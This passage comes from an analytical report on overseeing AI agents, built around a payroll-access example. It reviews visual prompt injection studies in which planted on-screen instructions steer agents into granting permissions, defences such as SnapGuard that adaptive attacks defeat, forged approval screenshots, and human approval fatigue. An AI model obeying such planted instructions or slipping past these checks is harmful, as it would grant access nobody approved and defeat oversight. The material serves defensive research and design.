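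The setting had a clearer effect. In high-risk settings, the classifier blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, but was not much better at telling them apart. It let through 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, and blocked 34.8% of safe ones, compared with 9.2%.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. With one run per request, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

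People also disagree about what a vague request permits. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether users had authorised 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks. For 28 of the changes, no clear majority said yes or no. For the other 78, the majority matched the researchers' answer 72 times. Asking just any reviewer about an unclear action may therefore not settle whether it was authorised. The action needs to go to somebody who knows what the request was meant to cover. For payroll rights, that is the payroll manager, who can also refuse.

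### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

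The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest with certain remote biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ou argues that when an output is irreversible, oversight beforehand is the only way to comply. That is a reasonable inference from the duty to let people reverse outputs, but the article doesn't state it.

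High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those used as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only resets passwords and adjusts access rights probably falls outside the definition. If the company also used it to help decide whom to promote or dismiss, the duties would apply.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

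Article 14 gives some support to both sides. A company could comply by using narrow permissions, good monitoring and a working stop button, without frequent prompts. But the article's warning about automation bias also covers a supervisor who trusts the classifier because it has been right all month.

### The action nobody sees

The obvious objection to asking less often is that people can't refuse an action they never hear about. When an automated check wrongly allows an action, nobody gets the prompt that might have led them to catch the mistake. Even an inattentive manager might notice that j.ortiz2 is the wrong account, but only if they receive a request.

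The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that blocking 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

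The best reply to the objection is to limit the agent's everyday credentials. If they can't grant payroll rights, an action the classifier misses will fail when it reaches the payroll system. The manager's approval can release a separate credential that works for one account and expires after ten minutes. The classifier's errors still matter, but only for actions the agent is able to take.

The reply depends on the limits covering every action that could give someone access to payroll, as well as payroll itself. If the agent can reset any employee's password without asking, it can reset the payroll manager's, and whoever receives the new password may be able to sign in and approve the request for j.ortiz.

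## Can a picture be trusted as the basis of an approval?

The j.ortiz request can involve two pictures: the chat screenshot attached to the ticket, and a capture of the payroll window sent to the manager. Either can fail in four ways: it may be fabricated, it may be genuine but old or from another request, it may be altered between the screen and the reader, or a person and a model may read it differently. These failures need different remedies, because even a perfect forgery detector would not flag a genuine but old screenshot.

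### Fabricated pictures

A forged chat in which the manager writes "Fine, sort Ortiz out" needs only a few legible words in a familiar layout. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available by 1 October 2026. Vendors advertise readable text in many languages and edits to small parts of an image, both of which are useful for forging a notice or an interface screenshot. Public reports can't show how often people use current models this way. But one participant in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a study of merchants and platform workers, said that fraudsters forge records of conversations to claim that a merchant agreed to a refund, which is very similar to the payroll case.

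No study published since mid-2025 seems to have asked people or models to judge pictures of approvals. In the closest study, *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real pictures of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had each of six image generators produce a counterpart to every picture. The 136 non-specialist participants judged 64.8% of the images correctly. On the two most convincing generators, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance.

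Four AI models given the same test never classified a real picture as fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators. If half the pictures that reached the IT-support agent were forgeries of that quality, it would accept all the real ones and 94.1% of the forgeries, so 48% of the pictures it accepted would be forged. Using several models wouldn't help much, because the four tended to make the same mistakes. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a person and a model together should catch more than either alone.

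A chat screenshot is mostly flat colour and text, so it probably offers fewer visual clues than a photograph of a dented car. Financial documents are a closer comparison. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents changed the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine documents, producing 134 forged files with the original layouts and amounts. Three experienced loan reviewers, who didn't know about the changes, marked 115 of 132 files as clear. Only 14 of their judgements (10.6%) included a valid reason for doubt, always a mismatched identifier, such as two account numbers in one statement. Reviewers also complained of cropped text and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine originals had the same flaws.

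The three reviewers reported a valid concern in 9 of the 23 judgements where a file contradicted itself, but in only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare it with another file. Three reviewers are too few to establish a general rate, the test included no genuine files for comparison, and a vendor, Scam.ai, was behind it. The pattern is still a reason for somebody checking the chat screenshot to pay more attention to names and dates than to the lettering, and to leave comparisons with other records to software.

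### Genuine pictures of something else

Suppose the payroll manager really wrote "Fine, sort Ortiz out" in March, about a broken login. Anyone in that chat could attach a screenshot of the message to a ticket in June. The screenshot would pass every test of authenticity because it is genuine. But it doesn't show which request the manager was answering, on what date, or whether somebody has already used the approval, and the reader needs to know all three.

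Text has the same weakness, since anyone can paste an old sentence into a new ticket. A screenshot is somewhat worse because the person who takes it chooses what it shows, and may leave out the date, the question the manager was answering, or a later message saying "actually, wait until Monday".

The screenshot of the payroll window can also go out of date if the list of accounts changes before the click. Liu and colleagues give this as one of three reasons a screen agent may click the wrong thing, along with misreading the screen and receiving an altered screenshot. They claim their proposed defence deals with misreading and partly with alteration, but not with delay. Taking a second screenshot just before the click reduces the risk but does not quite remove it.

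### Pictures altered on the way

An attacker who controls the program that supplies a screen agent's screenshots can show the model a harmless button where the real screen has a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on a mock security dashboard. A script stood in for the model and clicked where a deceived model would have clicked, which opened the dangerous function. The demonstration shows that such a click would do harm, but not how often a model would make it.

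The payroll manager could be deceived in the same way if that program also supplied the manager's screenshot. The deception might not be apparent from the log afterwards, because the altered picture would match the recorded click. An auditor could detect the alteration only if the log also included a capture taken directly from the display.

The proposed defence is a check outside the agent that compares the area around the click, and the agent's stated reasoning, with stored examples of permitted and forbidden actions. It blocks the click if either resembles a forbidden example. On the mock dashboard, it made the right decision in all eight cases, blocking five clicks and allowing three. In 13 scenarios based on OS-Harm, a benchmark of harm by screen agents, it blocked all seven harmful actions and allowed four of the six harmless ones.

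The seven blocked actions are less impressive than they sound, because in only one had the agent clicked a different button from the one it intended. The check stopped the other six because the button itself looked dangerous. A payroll system's "Grant" button might look dangerous even when someone used it properly. In another test, the researchers replaced an agent's real reasoning with a dangerous intention in 50 cases. The check caught all 50 replacements but wrongly rejected four of the 50 originals.

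The check adds only about 14 milliseconds per click. But a company would have to collect its own examples, because examples from a different kind of agent made the check reject every harmless instruction. The check also needs its own trustworthy screenshot, since a check that relied on the compromised program would receive the same image of the false button as the model. Liu and colleagues didn't test the check against an attacker trying to deceive it.

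### One picture, two readings

A person and a model can detect different text in the same picture, even if nobody has altered it since it was captured. Du and colleagues give the example of a screenshot that looks like an ordinary government form. Text recognition first found only the form, but after the software adjusted the contrast, it also found instructions to override the user's task. If the payroll window contained text like that, the manager would approve the form without seeing the instructions the agent acted on.

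Models also read screenshots less reliably than text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested whether they could detect planted instructions in web pages from the text and from a full-page screenshot. It scored them by F1, which is 100 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Model | Best score on text | Score on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 |
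| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 |

This is the most direct comparison of the two formats, and it favours text, though the margins vary widely. The models tested are small and cheap, and a purpose-built detector scored 93.3 on the same screenshots. Detecting a planted instruction is also a different task from judging whether an approval is genuine.

### How easily pictures mislead screen agents

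Researchers have studied planted instructions much more than forged approvals. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether agents would obey instructions visible on a page while doing an ordinary task. It has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. It tested eight agents, two with control of a whole computer and six confined to a browser.

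The two computer agents, both Claude models, completed the attacker's task in 0% to 51.3% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The browser agents did so in 16.7% to 100% of cases. Adding a warning to the agents' standing instructions lowered the rate for some combinations of agent and site and raised it for others.

Cao and colleagues attribute the computer agents' better results partly to protections that Anthropic builds into them. The figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they tested as both a computer agent and a browser agent, make this doubtful. As a computer agent, with the protections, it did much better on Amazon (31.7% against 100%, where lower is better) but much worse on the messaging service (46.2% against 16.7%). The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the protections.

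Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.7% of the time when a user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% of the time when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involved sending things, so an instruction to send something else fitted in. This is worrying for the IT-support agent because changing access rights is its ordinary work, so a planted request for admin rights would fit in just as well.

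SnapGuard, the detector that Du and colleagues published in April 2026, examines a screenshot before the agent acts on it. They tested it on 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight kinds of attack. It caught 66% of the attacks on average, with rates from 13% to 82% depending on the kind. GPT-4o caught 55% on the same task and raised no false alarms. Five detectors designed for text, given words extracted from the images, caught between 0% and 29%.

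SnapGuard also flagged 14% of the harmless screenshots. An agent that took 50 screenshots during a repair would trigger about seven false alarms. If each alarm went to a person, the detector would become another source of pointless prompts.

These tests used attacks fixed in advance, but a real attacker can look at a defence and try again. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against attacks that adapt. Its benchmark has 360 pages based on ten websites. Half the pages are for agents that see only screenshots, and half are for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a malicious file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission. For the adaptive tests, an AI model revised each page up to ten times in response to the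 defence.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the main types of defence. WARD is a trained detector, and DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed attack | Screenshots only, adaptive attack | With page elements, fixed attack | With page elements, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
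| Written warnings (three versions) | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Worked examples of safe behaviour | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent, and even in the best case a defence let through more than two thirds of them. WARD and SnapGuard had stopped every attack on browser agents when Zhang and colleagues tested them against the older VPI-Bench pop-ups, so a perfect score on a fixed test is poor evidence of safety.

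Retraining WARD on the new pages reduced successful attacks to zero, but WARD then flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. This test seems to have used only the fixed pages, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might beat it again.

The 92% figure is for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Many of the same pages also worked on two other fairly small models, but nobody tried them on a leading commercial agent. Anthropic's 0.09% figure for its latest models comes from different models and attacks, so a company can't use either figure as an estimate for its own agent.

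### What these tests leave out

All three studies measure whether software is misled, either the agent or the detector that protects it. None includes a person, such as a payroll manager, who looks at a screenshot and decides whether to approve the action. Cao and colleagues assume that the user has delegated the task and isn't watching. They say people can usually spot such attacks easily, but they didn't test this. They may be right about a pop-up that openly asks for bank details, but they are less likely to be right about Zhang and colleagues' pages, which look like ordinary notices.

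The results support the rule that images carry no authority by default. An agent so easily steered by pictures shouldn't also judge whether a picture proves that somebody approved an action. The results are much weaker evidence against showing the manager a screenshot. The most relevant finding there is that the November benchmark's screenshots didn't show where a button led, just as a capture of the payroll window doesn't show what "Grant" will do.

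### Signatures, credentials and page data

In a signed capture, the software that takes the screenshot also signs it with a secret key. The signature shows which device took the picture and that nobody has changed it since. If the software also signs the time and request number, nobody can reuse the picture for a later request.

But the signature covers only what was on the screen. If someone opens a forged chat on a company laptop and captures it, the picture will still have a valid signature. A signed capture is therefore most useful for the payroll window, where the manager wants to know what the screen showed, and least useful for the chat screenshot, where the agent needs to check whether the conversation took place. The agent must also have no access to the signing key, because a compromised agent could use it to sign an altered image.

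Content credentials are signed records attached to a media file that describe how it was created and edited, usually in a format called C2PA. Wu and colleagues explain that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but can't verify that the event it shows occurred. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a platform can remove them. An honest employee's chat screenshot may well lack credentials, so their absence doesn't suggest forgery. Credentials that name an image generator would be a good reason to reject the picture, but a careful forger will have removed them.

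Software that reads a form's fields directly can compare them with the picture. In a browser, it can also read the command attached to the button. These checks would expose an altered picture or a button whose action didn't match its label. They are worth making before every high-privilege click where the data is available.

The comparison is less useful on a page that an attacker controls, because the attacker can make the data and the visible page agree. The same is true if someone has tampered with the company's own page. The comparison cannot be used for a chat screenshot, which has no page behind it, or for old programs that expose only pixels. Even when the payroll form matches the record exactly, the match does not show whether the manager approved it.

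### Fetching the approval itself

The remaining remedy is to ignore the picture and look up the approval where the company keeps it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a forged payment screenshot, which causes a loss only if the accounts team accepts it instead of checking the transaction records. For payroll, separate software would check the approval system for an unused approval from the payroll manager giving j.ortiz admin rights for four hours. The decision would depend on that record, regardless of what the screenshot shows.

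This addresses forgery, alteration and misreading, because the decision does not rely on a picture. It also addresses the reuse of old approvals, provided the record includes the request number and shows whether the approval has already been used.

Retrieving the text alone isn't enough, because models often believe false claims about who wrote it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested labels that state where a message came from. Forging a strongly worded label raised a Claude model's rate of failing to refuse from 13% to 52%, even though its instructions described incoming content as untrusted. The paper concludes that a claim about origin counts as evidence only if it is authenticated outside the message, such as by a verified channel or a signature.

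The lookup also shouldn't depend on the agent deciding to make it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this problem. Its customer-service tickets show one side of a case, while the deciding facts are in an account page, an order history or a security log. In some cases, a refund that looks helpful would go to someone who has taken over the customer's account. A payroll system can avoid relying on the agent by refusing every grant until separate software has found the approval.

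Many companies have no approval system, and the manager's only "yes" may be in a chat. Software can fetch the original message from the chat service to confirm which account wrote it, when, and what came before and after. But "Fine, sort Ortiz out" is too vague to cover admin rights, so the manager has to answer again on a proper approval page. Even with an approval system, an attacker who has taken over the manager's account can create a genuine record. So can the agent if its account can edit the approval field, which is a real danger when the company keeps approvals in the ticket system the agent updates all day.

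The lookup can also fail when the approval system is offline, which is when someone is most likely to offer a screenshot instead. For payroll admin rights, the system should refuse and contact the named deputy. If staff can use a picture whenever the lookup fails, an attacker only needs to wait for a failure or cause one.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet separated the effect of the format from the effect of the channel. Kodathala and colleagues changed who wrote the approval page but always used text. *BrowseSafe++* changed the format but tested planted instructions. Tan and colleagues compared real and generated pictures but did not test a text version.

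A test that settled the matter would give the same approvers a series of requests like the one for j.ortiz, each with a supposed approval. Half the approvals would be genuine and half false, and each would appear as text for some approvers and as an image with the same wording for others. The false ones should include old and misapplied approvals as well as forgeries. In one round, every approval would arrive as a ticket attachment from an unverified sender, and in another, they would all arrive through a single signed-in channel. Both people and models should take the test, because an agent may see a screenshot attached to a ticket before a person does.

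The researchers would have to count how often people refused genuine approvals as well as how often they accepted false ones, since someone who refused everything would never be deceived. To distinguish a 10% rate of accepting false approvals from a 20% rate with reasonable confidence, they would need about 200 independent judgements of false approvals in each format. They would need more if each person made many judgements, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

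If people accepted false approvals equally often in both formats within each round, a company could focus on the channel rather than the format. If they accepted more false images than false text even through the signed-in channel, the company would have a reason to prefer text regardless of who could send the message.

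## Do people read what they approve?

The payroll manager can press Approve without noticing that the account is j.ortiz2, even if the approval page is accurate, arrives through a protected channel and releases only the action it shows. Habituation or automation bias can cause this, and each has different remedies.

Habituation is the decline in attention that follows repeated exposure to similar prompts. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain it with a psychological theory that the brain forms a model of a prompt on first seeing it and unconsciously compares later prompts with that model. If a new prompt looks similar, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the prompt itself. The manager's forty-first request of the day looks like the other forty apart from one digit, so it is the sort of prompt that people are likely to stop reading closely.

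In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically on only the second exposure to a warning. This suggests that attention fades well before a prompt becomes annoying, though it doesn't prove that somebody would miss a wrong account name.

Automation bias, the over-reliance that the EU's AI Act warns about, can occur without repeated exposure to approval requests. A manager seeing the approval page for the first time may approve a request because they assume the agent looked up the account correctly. Asking for approval less often should reduce habituation, but it could make automation bias worse, since the manager may assume that earlier checks have removed anything dangerous. Leaving the agent's explanation off the page is a more direct remedy. It made a large difference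 to the trusting simulated approver that Kodathala and colleagues tested, though nobody has repeated that test with people.

Most of the experiments on security prompts deal with habituation, and the main ones are older than today's agents.

### Retyping a suspicious name

The best evidence on typing comes from three experiments in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013). In the first, the researchers paid online workers to review three browser games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, claimed to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin and displayed an imitation of a Windows installation box. The box named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. The 2,277 people who reached the box each saw one of 12 designs. The table compares four of the designs.

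| Design | Installed from the false publisher | Installed from it and couldn't identify it afterwards | Installed from the real publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Extra pop-up asking the user to look at the name, with an OK button | 53 of 97 (55%) | 45 of 97 (46%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 of 96 (15%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
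| Retyping the name by hand, with pasting disabled | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

Retyping roughly halved installations from the false publisher and hardly affected installations from the real one. The extra click prevented far fewer bad installations, but the highlight and the wait prevented about as many as retyping did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making people stop and look, which designers can do without requiring typing.

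Thirty-one people retyped the false name and installed the software anyway. Of these, 23 later picked the false name out of a list, so they had read it and gone ahead. The other eight had typed the name themselves but apparently hadn't taken it in. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and still installed the software often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe. A payroll manager could likewise notice an odd account name and assume that IT had a reason for it.

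The second experiment, with 573 people, used a game that asked for extra permissions. When it asked for access to every file on the computer, 41 of 81 people (51%) who saw a plain box agreed, compared with 2 of 28 (7%) who had to retype the permission. But retyping also cut approvals of a harmless request to store a website cookie, from 47 of 82 (57%) to 7 of 30 (23%). Many people seem to have given up on the game rather than type. Once Bravo-Lillo and colleagues allowed for this, retyping was no longer significantly better than the plain box, except when they counted only people who couldn't afterwards say what they had allowed. The payroll manager can't give up on the job so easily, but might leave a legitimate request unanswered until the afternoon.

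### After many repetitions

Each person in those two experiments saw only one security prompt, so the experiments measured attention to something new. In the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people answer the same pop-up as many times as they could in five minutes. At first the only possible answer was "yes", and a line of text counted the pop-ups. For most groups, that line changed after two and a half minutes to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

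With a plain pop-up, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. The figure was 58% for people who had to trace the line with the mouse before they could answer, and 73% for people who had to retype it. The difference between tracing and retyping wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison also unfairly favoured retyping, because people in that group had much less opportunity to stop reading the pop-ups. Retyping was so slow that a typical person had answered only six pop-ups before the instruction appeared, compared with 54 in the plain group.

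Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues addressed this in their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, which controlled the number of pop-ups. As repetition increased, the share of people who responded to the change fell by a factor of three with a plain design, but didn't fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) later repeated the plain and tracing versions in *Replication*. The table shows how many people responded to the change the first time, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues print for both studies.

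| Pop-ups before the change | Plain, original | Plain, repeat | Tracing, original | Tracing, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Tracing beat the plain design in both studies, but in the replication it lost about a third of its effect between one pop-up and twenty. The evidence that such designs resist habituation is therefore weaker than it looked in 2014. Busse and colleagues didn't retest the retyping version. They note that its results improved with repetition in the original study, but that participants widely found it annoying.

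These experiments apply only partly to the payroll page. The participants were online workers earning a dollar or less, and they went through in minutes what a manager would experience over weeks. They had to notice a whole new sentence offering them an early finish, which is much easier to spot than an extra digit in an account name. On the other hand, the payroll manager knows the staff and the system, and has a reason to care about the answer.

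Retyping in these experiments also meant copying text from the box. None of the experiments tested the stricter version of typed authorisation, in which the page leaves out the account name. That version could work better.

### When a mistake costs something

Participants in the earlier habituation experiments lost almost nothing by answering carelessly. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with 1,236 online workers, some of whom had money at stake. In each confirmation box, participants chose whether to display a message. They were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Two groups earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message signed "Unknown". A third group got no bonus. After a warm-up of one, three or twenty boxes, everyone answered 41 more.

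The bonus lowered the share of unsafe choices by 12 percentage points at the smaller rate and 14 at the larger. A warm-up of twenty boxes raised that share by 16 points compared with a warm-up of one. Tracing the signature with the mouse had no clear effect after the short warm-up but offset nearly all of the increase after the long one. Most people who lost their bonus lost it on the first bad message after the warm-up.

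This is mildly encouraging for payroll, because a manager who will have to answer for a wrong grant probably reads more carefully than a volunteer with nothing to lose. But the participants lost their money immediately, while a misused admin account may go unnoticed for months. Busse and colleagues cite research showing that people learn more from a mistake when its consequences follow quickly. A manager who approves j.ortiz2 and hears nothing more is left believing the approval was fine.

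### Browser warnings in ordinary use

Usage logs show what people do when no researcher has set them a task, but not why. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) collected records of 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly from May and June 2013. They counted how often people ignored a warning and continued to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
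| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back in five of the six cases, so people can take prompts seriously. False alarms may partly explain the exception. Warnings about malicious software were almost always correct, but identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site had been set up badly. Chrome also repeated its identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to accept a site.

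Among Chrome's identity warnings, people ignored the most common type most often (81.8%) and the rarest of the three main types least often (57.4%). They also dismissed the most common type fastest. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, which is plausible, but the types differed in more than frequency. For example, people may have had good reasons to worry more about an expired certificate on a site that had worked the day before.

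An approval page for agents resembles the identity warning more than the malware warning, because nearly every request the manager sees will be legitimate and approving without reading will nearly always turn out well. A gate that appeared only when there was a serious and usually justified objection would be closer to the malware warning, and the manager might treat it the same way.

The logs also give designers reason to doubt that a second "are you sure?" box, a popular remedy, would help. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people continued past Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. They didn't vary the number of clicks within one browser, so the evidence is only suggestive,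 but it agrees with the weak result for the extra OK button in the Silverlight experiment.

Chrome users opened the explanation of the problem on only 1.6% of identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. If the payroll page puts "four hours" behind a link marked "more", the manager probably won't see it.

All the data came from users who shared their browser statistics, and the browser versions they used are now more than thirteen years old. The exact rates are therefore little use for predicting what a payroll manager would do. The spread from 7.2% to 70.2% is more informative, because it shows that quoting a single rate at which people ignore prompts would be misleading.

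### Changing how a prompt looks

If people stop noticing a prompt because it always looks the same, a designer can vary its appearance. Anderson and colleagues tested warnings that changed in appearance, once with brain scans and once by tracking mouse movements, and found that people habituated to them substantially less than to ordinary warnings.

Vance and colleagues then studied the effect over longer periods. In one experiment, they scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined and partly recovered overnight, but was still lower by the end of the week. It declined much less for warnings whose appearance varied, using a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

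The other experiment ran for three weeks on participants' own mobile devices. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* reports that participants were asked to install and evaluate three apps a day for 15 days from a store the researchers had built. Each installation showed a list of the permissions the app requested. People heeded these warnings substantially less as the weeks went by, but the decline was slower for those who saw varied designs. This is the most relevant of the older experiments because three prompts a day is close to a realistic number for an approver. It also shows that a low number of prompts doesn't prevent habituation altogether.

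Unlike typing, varying the appearance takes none of the manager's time. However, it suits warnings better than approval pages, because the manager needs to recognise the genuine approval page, and an imitation is harder to spot if the page looks different every day. A designer could keep the frame of the page constant and vary only how it emphasises the account, the role or the duration. That seems sensible, but these experiments didn't test it.

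### People supervising agents

There is much less evidence about agents. Most of the figures come from Anthropic. Some are from usage logs and others from a controlled test, and mixing the two makes them easy to misread.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. About half of active command-line users have let some commands run without a prompt. That finding is a snapshot from one month, so it can't show whether individual users became more permissive with experience, or whether the reason was fatigue or well-founded trust in the agent. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and check a sample of their decisions.

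The controlled test is more useful here because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. Paid testers caught 13.6% of them and missed 86.4%. The similarity to the 86% of people who got the plain pop-up wrong in 2013 is a coincidence, since the tasks were very different. The testers were also not protecting their own data, and the experiment with the bonus suggests that people with something to lose would do better. Anthropic commissioned the study and had a product to compare with the testers. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large upward correction to be reassuring.

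The small study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger suggests that a better display helps, but no study seems to have compared typed approval of an agent's actions with approval by click.

### Typing against clicking

In the 2013 pop-up experiment, the median person took 58 seconds to deal with the first pop-up that required retyping and about 16 seconds once they were used to it. Tracing fell from 37 seconds to 5, and a plain click from 10 seconds to 1. Practice removes most of the time tracing takes but leaves typing much slower than a click, roughly as one would expect if people can learn to skip the reading but still have to press the keys.

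Typing also produces errors that clicking doesn't. If the manager got one character in a hundred wrong and corrected none of them, a 45-character sentence would contain at least one mistake 36% of the time. People correct most of their slips as they type, but the page will still refuse some honest attempts. If the refusal reads "expected j.ortiz2", it gives the manager the wrong account name, and they will probably type it and try again. "The account doesn't match the request" doesn't reveal the name, so the manager has to go back to their own records.

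Typing is worth the effort only if the manager supplies the details independently, and blocking pasting doesn't ensure that. The eight people who copied "Miicr0s0ft" without taking it in had to type it because pasting was disabled.

Typing each character takes more effort for people with dyslexia, a tremor or a temporary injury. Tracing is worse for some of them because it requires a steady hand on a mouse, and people who can't see the line can't trace it. A designer can let the manager choose the account from the staff directory and the duration from a list, with nothing selected in advance. The manager still supplies the answer independently, with most of the typing removed. However, the manager might now select the wrong neighbouring account in the directory, such as j.ortiz2 instead of j.ortiz.

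Typing an authorisation adds little to the delay in urgent work. If payroll fails the night before payday, thirty seconds of typing hardly matters beside the time it takes to reach somebody entitled to approve the repair. The pressure to approve is more of a problem. A manager who knows that five hundred people are waiting for their wages will copy whatever text is on the page to make the box accept it. An attacker can create the same pressure by writing "urgent" in a ticket, so managers are least likely to type their own words when a false request is most likely to succeed.

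### How much gets through, and how long it takes

The dispute between asking often and asking rarely can be put as a small calculation. Let m be the share of harmful actions that run without reaching a person, because the gate failed to stop them. Let h be the share of the remaining harmful actions that people wrongly approve. The share that gets through is then

```
m + (1 − m) × h
```

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

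| Design | m | h | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Asks rarely, and people read more carefully | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Asks rarely, and people read no better | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The second design misses twice as many harmful actions at the gate but lets through less than half as many overall. The third row shows how much this depends on people paying more attention, though a small improvement is enough. With m at 0.10, the design that rarely requests approval lets through fewer harmful actions overall once h falls below 0.58. When people approve most of what they see, a slightly better gate makes little difference to the total, because they approve most of the additional harmful actions it catches.

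The experiments give some support to the assumption that h falls when prompts are rarer. In Busse and colleagues' replication, 72% of people missed the change after one plain pop-up and 85% after twenty. Replacing 0.20 and 0.60 with those rates gives totals of 75% for the design that asks rarely and 86% for the one that asks about nearly everything. Asking rarely still does better, but by much less, and a company should not accept either result for payroll admin rights.

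The formula counts every harmful action equally. If the extra 5% that gets past the gate includes grants of payroll rights, and the actions that people catch are mostly deleted drafts, the total falls even though the damage rises. The value of h also depends on which cases the gate sends to people. If the gate settles all the easy cases, the manager sees only the difficult ones, such as j.ortiz2, and h could rise even though the manager is reading more carefully.

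Confirming 400 actions a day at 5 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. Typing four authorisations at 30 seconds each takes 2 minutes, or just under 4 minutes if each takes as long as that first retyped pop-up in 2013. Nearly all of the saving comes from asking four times instead of 400. Four clicks would take 20 seconds, so typing adds 100 seconds a day. Typing all 400 authorisations would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and people would soon find a way around it. Typing is therefore practical only if requests are rare.

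### Changing one term

An experiment could compare the forms of approval by changing a single important term in an otherwise realistic request. Participants should be people who approve access or payments for a living. Each would receive a brief with the correct details, as a manager would have from a staff directory or a colleague, and then work through a series of requests from an agent. Nearly all would match the brief, but one would name j.ortiz2 instead of j.ortiz, four days instead of four hours, or the live system instead of the test system.

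The researchers would assign each person at random to one of four forms:

- a text record with an Approve button
- a screenshot of the payroll form, with the same details legible and the same button
- a text record, with a box in which to retype it
- a text record without the account name or the duration, which the person has to supply from the brief.

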